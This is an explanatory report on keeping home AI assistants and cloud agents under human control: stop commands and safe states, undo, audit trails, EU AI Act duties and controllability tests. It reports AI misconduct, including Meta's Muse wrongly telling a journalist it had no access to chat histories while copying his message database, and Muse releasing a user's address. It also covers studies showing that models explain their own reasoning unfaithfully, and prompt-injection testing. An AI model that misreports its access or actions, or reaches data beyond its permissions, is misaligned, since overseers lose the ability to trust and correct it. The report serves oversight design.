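The model is still useful for interpreting a sentence such as "Stop, not the lights, the door." The executor should pause everything at the word "stop," and the model can then work out what the user meant. "Stop by the bakery tomorrow" would also cause a pause, but only for a second or two.

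### Why an immediate halt can be wrong

If a motorized bolt loses power halfway, the door looks locked but may open with a push. If the executor stops a purchase after the payment but before the order, Nora has paid for nothing. A stop should put the system in a *safe state*, meaning that people can leave it as it is without further harm.

Industrial machine builders have worked on this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes. A Category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt with the power on, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards.

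Category 1 suits heavy, fast machines that would injure someone or damage themselves if they stopped immediately, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains. Category 2 suits machines that need power while stopped, such as to keep hydraulic oil circulating, but it isn't acceptable as an emergency stop.

The categories don't cover home assistants, but the same distinctions help when a builder plans a stop for each action.

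| What is running | Result of halting at once | Safe state | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken announcement | No harm | Silence | 0 |
| Oven heating | The cooling fan stops while the oven is hot | Heating off, fan on until the oven cools | 1 |
| Bolt turning | The bolt may rest halfway | The bolt back where it was before the command | 1 |
| Purchase in progress | A payment without an order | Either no payment or a complete order that Nora can cancel | 1 |
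| Heating in a frost | Pipes may freeze | A low temperature that protects the pipes | 2 |

The safe position for the bolt depends on the mistake. If Nora says "stop" while the door is locking, perhaps because Tomas is outside, the bolt should go back to unlocked, and if the door is unlocking, it should go back to locked. Returning the bolt to its earlier position works in both cases, without the system having to guess her reasons. According to the scope of the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, reversing a movement can be part of an emergency stop (BSI's *BS EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015)).

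An earlier edition, ISO (2006), required that a single human action start an emergency stop, and defined the stop device as one that people operate by hand. A spoken stop does not meet this standard, because somebody has to say the right word loudly enough and several programs have to work. The oven therefore needs a knob that cuts the heating even when the assistant, the network and the cloud are not working.

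### Reverse, compensate or accept

People often stop an assistant partway through a task with several steps. On a Friday afternoon, Nora tells the assistant to get everything ready for a weekend at her sister's. She approves the train tickets and the text to a neighbor. Then Ida gets a fever, and Nora says, "Stop, we're staying home."

| Step | When Nora says "stop" | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
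| Lower the heating from 20 to 16 °C | Done | Set it back to 20 °C |
| Cancel Saturday's groceries | Done | Order them again, if there is still a delivery slot |
| Ask a neighbor to water the plants | Done, and the neighbor has read it | Send a second message |
| Buy nonrefundable train tickets | Not done yet | Drop the step |

The heating change is *reversible*, because the assistant can easily restore the earlier setting. The new grocery order is a *compensating step*, an action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, and it may fail or cost more than the original. The neighbor can't unread the message, and a second message only corrects the plan. The family saved the price of the tickets because the assistant had left the irreversible step until last. An assistant should put irreversible steps last whenever the task allows it.

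To reverse a step, the executor has to save the old value before it changes anything. If it recorded only "set to 16", it would have no record of the earlier temperature to restore. When several steps depend on each other, it should reverse the latest one first.

Someone else may have changed the same thing in the meantime. If Nora's father has turned the thermostat up to 22 °C, an undo that sets it to 20 °C would override him. AI Engineer's *Personal Agents* describes how a calendar service handles a similar conflict. Each version of an appointment has a tag, and the agent sends the tag it last saw with each change. If a person has edited the appointment since then, the service rejects the change, and the agent has to read the new version and reconsider. A thermostat could use the same method.

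Undoing an action is also an action, so it needs permission for whatever it does. Under the household's rules, anyone may lock the front door. If anyone could also say "undo that", a friend of Ida's without permission to unlock the door could do so by locking it and then undoing the lock.

Sometimes the executor can't determine whether a step happened, for example when the connection fails just after it sends a grocery order. It should check the order's status with the shop before cancelling or repeating anything, because a wrong guess could leave the family with two orders or none.

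The amount of damage to repair depends on how fast the agent acts as well as how long it takes to stop it. An agent that deletes five emails a second removes 200 in the 40 seconds someone might need to reach another room. If the executor allowed only one deletion a second, a spoken stop that took 4.4 seconds would limit the loss to about four emails. The executor should also restrict the agent to moving messages to the trash and leave emptying it to a person, so that most deletions can be undone.

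### Stop controls in current products

Many smart speakers have a switch that turns off the microphones. The switch protects well against false activations, but it is a poor way to stop an action. Routines and agents keep running, and nobody can stop them by voice until someone turns the microphones back on.

A knob, a dial or the inside handle of a lock works without a network, but the software may send another command a few minutes later. If Nora turns off the oven by hand, the executor should treat that as a stop and block further automatic commands to the oven until someone asks for it again.

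On February 25, 2026, Google announced a limited preview of background tasks for Gemini on Android, at first mainly for ordering food, groceries and rides. According to AI Engineer, the user can monitor a task, take it over or stop it. Taking over a half-completed order is often better than stopping it, because the user can see the basket and finish the order correctly. A speaker without a screen can't offer this by itself, but it could pause the order and send it to Nora's phone. AI Engineer also points out that Google's announcement described a design and gave no measurements of how reliably the feature completes tasks.

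Sataua reports that Muse and dots run on their own cloud computers. According to Shivam's *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you*, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Switching off the phone doesn't stop the agent either, and it takes away the owner's nearest control. Muse users can't run to the computer their agent is on, as Yue could with her Mac mini.

| Control | What it stops | What can continue |
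|---|---|---|
| Microphone switch | New spoken requests, including "stop" | Routines, inferred actions and agents |
| Knob, dial or handle | One device | The task that was controlling it |
| Stop phrase in OpenClaw | The current run, its queue and its helper agents | Processes the agent left in the background |
| Stop control for Gemini on Android | The background task | The effects of steps it has already completed |
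| Disconnecting a service from Muse | Further use of that service | Work in other services |
| Closing the Muse app | Nothing | Everything |

Shivam reports that users can change Muse's permissions or disconnect a service at any time, but doesn't mention a control that pauses all its work at once. Meta may offer one. Disconnecting services one by one is slow in an emergency and can leave a task half finished.

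The Sentinel already has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, so it is an obvious place for a stop control. A stop there would hold back every outgoing action.

The owner of any cloud agent should be able to stop it from a browser on a borrowed computer, in case they have lost their phone. The agent's permission to act should also expire after, say, a minute unless the server that receives stop requests renews it. Then, if that server fails, the agent pauses instead of continuing when no one can stop it.

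AI Engineer notes that a saved record of where a task left off doesn't renew the permission to do it. If Tomas pauses an agent on Monday and resumes it on Thursday, the agent should first check whether he still wants the result and whether he has already done the work himself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the manufacturer, builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the *deployer*, the organization or person using it professionally. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

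According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide against using it, override its output, and intervene or interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A spoken command could perhaps count as a similar procedure, but it would have to bring the system to a safe state, which an abrupt loss of power may not do.

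These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or law enforcement, but these have little to do with controlling ovens and lights. A system also qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

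In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component either is meant to prevent harm or would endanger health, safety or property if it failed. Most home assistants probably meet neither test. Nor does most AI in thermostats, washing machines and televisions, because its purpose is comfort or efficiency and a fault usually causes only inconvenience. The draft gives the example of a system that plans heating times around a family's habits. By contrast, AI that optimizes combustion in a household gas appliance could be a safety component, since a fault might produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

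A footnote names smart door locks, thermostats and child locks as possible exceptions, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially around children and vulnerable people. An assistant that can turn on an oven might also be an exception. Under the draft, purely financial loss and harm to reputation don't count as danger, so the risk of a wrong order or an embarrassing message wouldn't make an assistant an exception.

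Even a lock that counts as a safety component would be high-risk only if it also met the condition about outside assessment. The draft notes that the EU's law on radio equipment, which covers many wireless products, lets manufacturers assess safety themselves without mandatory standards. That may keep many locks out of the high-risk group. The Commission could still change the draft guidelines after its consultation.

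The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so Nora and Tomas would not be deployers of a high-risk lock in their own home. Article 14 suits a family less well than a company with trained staff.

The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for AI in regulated products, the relevant group for a lock, is August 2, 2028. The amendments also exempted machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

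The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By the October 2026 update, they had published one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so manufacturers had no harmonized standard that explained how a stop without a button could satisfy Article 14.

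## Show what the system did and keep a record

People can stop or undo an action only if they find out about it, and what they need to know depends on when they find out. Someone in the kitchen has to know immediately that the speaker is recording. In the evening, the owner may want to read what the assistant did while the house was empty. Someone investigating a problem, such as Nora trying to explain a strange delivery, needs the full audit trail. A spoken message with that much detail would be too long to listen to while cooking.

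### Signals for the room and summaries for the owner

When an Echo speaker detects its wake word, a light turns blue to show that it is recording and sending sound to the cloud, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Pressing the microphone button cuts the power to the microphones and turns on a red light. Owners can also set the speaker to play a short tone whenever it sends sound, but only certain models do this by default. The tone matters more with Alexa+, because Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for people who join, which lets the speaker accept further requests without the wake word. On most models, a light is the only default sign that it is doing so.

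A smart speaker should show a light and play a tone whenever it records without a wake word, because Nora can't see the light when her back is turned and a deaf guest can't hear the tone. It also needs a separate signal for acting on its own, since the recording light doesn't come on when a routine turns off the oven.

No one seems to have measured how many such signals people hear at home before they stop noticing them. The "cry-wolf" effect in the FAA's standard is a reason to use sound only when the listener can act on it. The assistant already announces that it will lock the door at 11 p.m., so it needs to speak again only if the lock fails, to say "The front door didn't lock." Likewise, a notice should reach a parent's phone immediately only if the parent can still undo the action or needs to deal with its result.

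Everything else can wait for a summary, which should list unusual actions first. Suppose the assistant takes 40 actions a day and one in 100 is wrong. A complete weekly list has 280 entries, about three of them wrong, and hardly anyone will read it. The assistant could instead pick out actions that failed, that it inferred, that it had never done before or that somebody reversed by hand. If that leaves 12 entries, including two of the three mistakes, Nora has a much better chance of noticing those two.

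A daily summary of about five lines is a reasonable start. One line might read, "I lowered the heating at 2:00 because the house seemed empty, and someone raised it at 2:20." If a parent leaves several summaries in a row unopened, the assistant should switch to a weekly one but keep sending the immediate notices about the door, the oven and money.

### A complete entry for a mistaken order

One Friday, the supermarket delivers five one-kilogram bags of lemons. Nora had asked for five lemons. The audit trail contains this invented entry:

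| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, November 12, 2026, 17:42:06 |
| Trigger | Spoken request, kitchen speaker |
| Evidence for the trigger | Wake-word score 0.81 (threshold 0.57); match with Nora's voice 0.93 (threshold 0.85); passed the check for unintended speech |
| What the assistant understood | Transcript: "order five lemons"; interpretation: buy lemons, quantity 5 |
| Permission relied on | Grocery orders, valid until January 21; $21 already spent this week, $25 for this order, limit $50 |
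| Action and details | Order "Lemons, 1 kg bag", quantity 5, at $4 each, plus $5 for delivery |
| Result | Shop accepted the order at 17:42:09; speaker said, "I've ordered your lemons for $25" |
| How to undo it | Cancel with the shop until 20:00 on Thursday |

To trace the fault, Nora or a support engineer reads down the entry until a row doesn't match the one before it. The wake-word and voice scores are well above their thresholds, and the transcript matches what Nora remembers saying. The permission was valid too, since $21 and $25 make $46. The first mismatch is between "quantity 5" and five one-kilogram bags, because the model treated a bag as a single lemon.

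The second fault, shown in the result row, is that the spoken report left out the number and size of the bags, so Nora didn't learn about the mistake while she could still cancel. The executor should ask when the shop's unit differs from the one in the request, and the report should include quantity and size. A lower spending limit or a stricter voice match would have been the wrong fix.

Other mistakes would show up differently in the record. If the transcript read "order fifteen lemons", the error would be in speech recognition. If the voice score were barely above its threshold, Ida might have placed the order. For an inferred action, the evidence should include the sensor readings, their times and the probability the software calculated from them.

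If the assistant asked a question first, the entry also needs the exact wording, the answer, who gave it and how quickly. A "yes" half a second into a long question suggests that the person didn't listen to the rest. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss failures in how people and AI share the work. Its proposed log also records when authority passes between person and AI, when a person had a chance to intervene, how the two repaired misunderstandings and who made the final decision. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and a real dispute over an airline's chatbot, so it supports the choice of fields but doesn't show that recording them reduces mistakes.

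The executor should also record refused and cancelled actions, because the parents would want to know about a series of refused attempts to unlock the door. Like entries for SpotMe's decisions to stay silent, these entries don't need to include what anyone said.

### Why the executor should write the record

A language model generates an explanation of why it ordered the bags the same way it generates other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the process that led to the order. It is still tempting to ask for one, because it comes immediately and in plain language.

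In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints to test questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test also covered reasoning written before an answer, whereas Nora would be asking for an explanation afterwards. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept an assistant's explanation as proof.

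In September 2026, Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., had been texting a podcast cohost about the new iPhone when Meta's AI agent Muse proposed the subject for an article, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages. Muse replied that its Mac app could see incoming notifications but had no access to chat histories. Aten then found that Muse was synchronizing the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462.

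The suggestion may have come from a notification. But the claim about chat histories is hard to reconcile with the database, and it was unclear how Muse had gained access to it. If the software that opened the database had logged every read, Aten could have learned which messages it copied without relying on Muse's answer. In Robb's keyboard sale, too, the only explanation came from Muse, which attributed the problem to its automatic replies. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that Robb's screenshots don't establish why Muse released his address, and that finding out would take a log or an explanation from Meta.

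The executor is better placed than the model to write the record because every command passes through it. It has the exact command, the time and the device's reply, even if the model's later account differs. Other programs should add the values they calculated, such as the wake-word score, the voice match and the permission that applied. The model may add an explanation in a separate field, labeled as the model's own, but it shouldn't be able to change or delete anything in the record.

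The executor should open a log entry before it sends a command and complete it when the device replies. If the power fails in between, the unfinished entry shows which command someone has to check. If the executor can't write to the log, it should refuse to unlock the door or spend money, but it should still turn off the oven.

This log records only the model's input and output, so it can't show why the model confused bags with lemons. An engineer can look for the cause by rerunning the request several times on the same version of the model, so the entry should also include the version number. If eight of ten runs produce bags, the mistake is typical rather than rare.

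Meta promises Muse users "a complete audit trail" but doesn't say on its launch page which program writes it. The Sentinel would be a good choice to record outgoing actions, since it has to approve them all. Another program would have to record what Muse reads from data already on its own machine.

### How chained hashes reveal later changes

Even an accurate log is unreliable if someone can change it afterwards. After a burglary, a manufacturer might want to delete the record of the command that unlocked the door, and so might a family member who gave the command by mistake.

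A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. The same data always produce the same hash, while changing one character produces a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, the software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the procedure, and hₙ is the hash of entry n. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. In a toy example, each entry is a two-digit number. The procedure multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 10, and someone later changes the first entry from 48 to 12.

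| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Changed value | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 78 | 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 17 | 51 | 17 | 43 |
| 3 | 64 | 17 | 64 | 93 |

Only the first entry changed, but all three hashes are now different. Anyone who kept the old final hash, 17, can tell that someone altered the log. This toy procedure is easy to cheat, because a second change could bring the final hash back to 17. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

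A person who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate the hashes to match. So the software should send the latest hash to places that person doesn't control, such as both parents' phones, every night. The parents can then detect changes to anything logged before the last copy was sent, but not to entries logged since. A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the executor never logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

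Removing an old entry breaks the chain that reveals tampering, so the software can store the recording and transcript separately and put only their hashes in the entry. Nora can then delete what she said without affecting the chain. The software should add a long random number to the recording and transcript before hashing them, and delete that number when she deletes the speech. Otherwise, someone could hash a few likely sentences, such as "unlock the front door", and see which one matched.

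### What users can see today

Alexa's history is mostly a record of conversations. Amazon's *Review Your Alexa History* explains how to filter it by date, device or profile. Users can play a recording and see how Alexa responded, according to TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them*. This would help Nora check whether Alexa misheard a number. It would be less help in explaining a routine that runs at 11 p.m., because there is no request to play back.

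Google's Home app has an Activity tab that lists events from the home's devices, and a paid plan adds a daily written summary called Home Brief. Because a language model writes such summaries, each sentence should link to the events it describes so the owner can check it.

Besides the record of its actions and permissions, Muse lets users see and edit what it remembers and tell it to forget a topic or a person. Meta suggests asking Muse what it is doing and what it can access. This is convenient, but given Aten's experience, users should check the answer against the permissions in the settings.

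Dots have gained a similar overview since their launch. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December 2026, says that tapping a dot's profile shows its current work across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, what it is watching in the background and its recent results. Users can also delete tasks there. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* says users can open the dot's cloud computer at any time to check on its work, but they would need a saved record to review that work the next morning.

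During proactive research, a dot can save private notes from connected apps. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that users couldn't view or edit individual memories at the end of September. OpenAI has since announced a privacy center for dots, which may have changed this.

Resetting a dot deletes its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks, and resetting Muse deletes all its data. An owner who resets an agent right after it makes a mistake may therefore destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The product should offer the owner a copy of the audit trail before the reset.

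### Keeping speech as proof

The transcript in the lemon entry is the software's interpretation of what Nora said. If it read "unlock" and she insisted she had said "lock", only a recording could settle the dispute. But a recording also captures her tone of voice, the conversation behind her and the sounds of anyone else in the kitchen.

If the family makes 40 three-second requests a day, the history would hold about 21,900 recordings, or 18 hours of speech, after 18 months, the longest automatic deletion period Amazon offers. It would hold about three hours after three months, the other period offered, and only 14 minutes after a week. At one false activation a day, the 18-month history would also include nearly 550 unintended recordings.

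Amazon customers can also choose not to save recordings. Transcripts then remain until a chat has been inactive for 30 days, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. But Amazon also deletes the account's voice IDs, which weakens oversight. Nora and Tomas would have to keep recordings if they wanted Alexa to recognize who is ordering groceries. Even automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months can disable voice ID if it removes the recordings Alexa used to learn the voice.

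A product can recognize speakers without keeping a history of their requests. It could store a numerical voice profile separately and delete each new recording after comparing it with the profile. The profile would still be sensitive because it identifies a person, but it wouldn't contain conversations.

Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could choose to keep their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud, according to WashU, the news site of Washington University in St. Louis. The speaker converted speech to text itself and sent only the text. Amazon then ended the option and now sends all voice commands to the cloud. Amazon said that only a very small minority of customers had used the option, but people may leave a setting alone because they don't know about it.

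Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist quoted by WashU, explains that speakers lack the computing power for large AI models but that other designs would give users more control over their data. The discontinued option supports part of his argument, since speakers that offered it could already turn commands into text. Text is enough for many requests, and a text record is less intrusive than a voice recording.

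Transcripts need limits too, because a parent who asks a company to delete a child's recordings will reasonably expect it to delete the transcripts as well. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and of keeping some transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law, and the settlement didn't prove that it had, but the company agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and change how it handled deletion.

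Guests have even less control. Nora's father has no access to the account that holds his recordings, so a spoken request such as "Delete what I just said" would be easiest for him. Older Alexa versions accept that phrase, but Alexa+ doesn't, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. An assistant should let anyone delete their own recent speech this way but keep the record of the action, so that Ida can't order something and then erase the evidence.

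Amazon already separates speech from action records in a similar way. After customers delete their speech, it may keep records of the actions Alexa took, to process orders and keep timers running. It may also keep records of products people searched for, which goes beyond what an audit trail needs.

For the example household, the retention periods could depend on the harm an action can do. These periods are judgment calls, and Amazon doesn't offer these settings.

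| Event | Recording | Transcript | Rest of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activation | Delete at once | None | 30 days: time and score only |
| Lights and thermostat | Delete after processing | 7 days | 30 days |
| Oven on or off, locking the door | 48 hours | 30 days | 6 months |
| Grocery order | Until the day after delivery | 30 days | 6 months |
| Unlocking, messages, changed permissions | 7 days, confirmation exchange only | 30 days | 1 year |

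If someone reports a mistake, the assistant should keep the relevant recording until the mistake is resolved. Even then, it should delete recordings of Ida and unknown voices right after processing. This loses little evidence, because the household doesn't accept serious commands from them.

People can also use a long record to monitor each other. If Tomas can filter the history by profile, he can read everything Nora asked. Each adult should see the full text of only their own requests. For shared devices, both can see that someone unlocked the front door at 16:10, but not who did it unless one of them opens an investigation, which notifies the other.

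### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which most home assistants probably aren't. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

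Article 12 requires specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other high-risk systems must log events that provide traceability appropriate to their intended purpose, but the provider chooses the fields. The extra fields in the *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper are one interpretation of that duty and don't appear in the article. The article also doesn't generally require recordings of speech, so a provider can log a spoken command without keeping the audio.

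Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both rules apply unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

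As private users, Nora and Tomas wouldn't have these duties. A care home that installed a high-risk door lock would be a deployer. If the logs are on the manufacturer's server, the care home may not control them and couldn't keep them itself. The purchase contract should set how quickly the care home can get them, since it may need them the morning after a resident goes missing.

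## Test whether people can control the system

Someone has to try the controls to find out whether people would catch a mistake in time. A good audit trail can't show this, although it helps explain a bad delivery afterward. A manufacturer should run the five tests below in many homes before it sells a product, and a family can run smaller versions in its own home.

### Five tests

Counting *unrequested actions* takes about four weeks of normal use in at least 20 homes. Each evening, a resident reviews the day's actions and marks any that nobody had asked for, set up in a routine or allowed the assistant to take on its own. The resident records wrong guesses, such as lowering the heating with someone at home, separately because the family had allowed the assistant to guess. The tester then reports the number of unrequested actions per household per week. A single unrequested unlocking is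 a failure, however low the average. If a family marks nothing for four weeks, the tester should review part of the log with them, since they may have stopped reading it.

To measure the catch rate, the tester *plants wrong proposals* among ordinary questions, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. For example, Nora asks the assistant to text her sister, and it offers to send the message to her boss. The executor holds the message back whatever she answers. Residents agree beforehand that a few questions will be wrong, but they don't know which. One or two a month per person is enough, because someone who has just caught one will probably listen more closely for a while. The tester also counts how often people refuse correct proposals. The control fails if the catch rate is too low to justify asking the questions, or if it drops as people answer more of them.

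The *time to halt* runs from the start of the spoken stop command until the device is at rest in its safe state. The tester should film the device instead of trusting a spoken "I've stopped", and let people use their own words. The results must include missed attempts. If 18 of 20 attempts take 1.8 seconds and the other two do nothing, the average of the successful attempts is still 1.8 seconds, even though one attempt in ten failed. Slow cases also matter more than the average. *MiCU* (2026), a paper on the model that interprets commands for Xiaomi's smart-home service, reports times of 173 milliseconds on average and 263 milliseconds or less for 95% of requests. These times cover only one part of the delay between "stop" and the halt. A device fails the test if it halts too late to prevent the harm, halts in an unsafe state, or resumes the task by itself.

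A *withdrawn permission* has to stop working everywhere, so the tester first lists every route to the action. For grocery orders in Nora's house, these are two speakers, two phones, any routine that orders food and any order the assistant has already planned. The tester then tries each route before and after the withdrawal, as Michael and Roesner did with commercial agents. One device should be offline during the withdrawal and reconnect afterwards, because it may still hold the old permission. The system fails if even one order goes through after the withdrawal. To test forgetting, the tester can put an invented afternoon appointment in the calendar and let the assistant read it. The tester then withdraws access, tells the assistant to forget what it read and asks about that afternoon.

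The last test is whether people *can say what the system did yesterday*. The tester reads each resident ten statements, such as "The assistant turned off the oven in the afternoon," half of them false. Residents answer first from memory and then with whatever help the product offers. Someone who guesses gets eight or more right about 5% of the time and nine or more about 1%, so nine is a sensible minimum. The product fails if residents score below nine even with the daily summary in front of them.

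In all five tests, someone other than the assistant must judge the outcome. Peng and colleagues had two people check an agent's claims of success against screenshots and logs. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had completed each of the first 100 requests, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### How many trials are enough

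Suppose people say "stop" 300 times and the assistant halts every time. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n. Thirty successes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and showing that a lock fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

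For a measured rate *c*, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points for the 143 catches in 1,053 that Anthropic measured. A small study is much less precise. If 36 of 40 people catch a planted proposal, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%, based on a formula suited to small samples.

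Measuring how often rare events happen takes many weeks as well as many homes. If 20 homes observed for four weeks (80 household-weeks) had three unrequested actions in total, the estimated rate would be about two per household per year, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 5.7. That range includes both the earlier estimate of 1.8 a year and a rate three times as high.

All these figures assume independent trials, but trials in one home aren't independent. Three hundred attempts in Nora's kitchen share a microphone, a fan and a few voices. If her father's "stop" fails once because the fan is on, it will probably fail again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of trials per home and *r* is how strongly results within a home resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The table uses an invented *r* of 0.2 and assumes no failures.

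| 300 trials spread over | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 300 homes | 300 | 1% |
| 100 homes | 214 | 1.4% |
| 10 homes | 44 | 7% |
| 1 home | 5 | 46% |

The same caution applies to published results. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text on a web page or in a file to try to take over an agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. If the attacks were independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario nearly always have the same result, the limit is closer to 4%.

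### Who to test, and where

An average can hide the fact that a control often fails for one group of people. Suppose 180 of 200 attempts to stop the assistant come from people with clear speech, and 2% of those fail. The other 20 come from people with slurred speech, and 30% of those fail. The overall failure rate is only about 5%, so each group needs its own result and pass level.

The best-known measurement of unequal speech recognition dates from 2020, when a team led from Stanford University ran interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans through recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the software got 19% of words wrong for the white speakers and 35% for the Black speakers. Recognizers have changed a lot since then and the gap may have shrunk, but manufacturers can't assume it has, because no comparable measurement seems to exist for the home assistants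 of 2026.

Newer test collections don't answer this question. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) includes hesitant speech, background noise, bystanders, and the voices of girls, boys, women and men. But software generated the speech in 1,360 of the 1,632 episodes, and five people acted out the rest. The paper breaks down its results by request and difficulty, not by speaker. Synthetic voices can't replace testing with people who stutter or speak with an accent.

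| Person or condition | What may fail | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Child | "Stop" goes unrecognized, or the voice passes as a parent's | Stopping the oven, then ordering groceries |
| Older person with hearing loss | A veto window passes unheard | A warning about the oven with the television on |
| Deaf person | Every spoken warning | The same warning by light and phone |
| Person who stutters or has slurred speech | The assistant cuts off the answer | Confirming and stopping at the person's own pace |
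| Person with an accent | Names, amounts, "lock" and "unlock" | A message and an order with a number in it |
| Blind person | Lights and on-screen records | Finding out by voice what happened yesterday |
| Another room, with the fan on | The speaker misses the word | "Stop" from the hall |
| Network failure | Speech recognition, notices, withdrawals | Unplugging the router while the oven heats |

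### Benchmarks with requests the assistant should refuse

Tests with people are slow, so researchers also test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The most useful benchmarks for oversight include requests that an assistant should refuse or question. People do make such requests, as in the field study by Peng and colleagues, where 28 of 604 tasks could not be done on the website where people requested them.

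For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 170,000 requests for 100 simulated homes. Some requests involve a device or function the home doesn't have. The model succeeds on a request only if it gets every part right.

| Request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with four examples | o3-mini with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| Invalid, one device | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
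| Valid, several devices | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Invalid, several devices | 0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, partly valid | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

GPT-4o scored 0% on invalid requests involving several devices, but 61.9% when given four examples, so it probably failed at first partly because it hadn't been shown how to answer them. The highest score on these requests was 79.2%, from o1-mini. The test set has only 97 of them, so the 61.9% has a margin of error of nearly ten points.

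These models are now old, and the newer HomeBench scores cover only part of the question. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026) describes a system that tries to reject impossible requests before it plans any action. It succeeded on 58.6% of all requests, compared with 30.0% for its baseline, but on only 24.5% of the partly valid ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that a small model tuned together with its surrounding software beat the larger GLM-5.3 by 4.9 points. That result covers valid requests for several devices, so it does not measure refusals.

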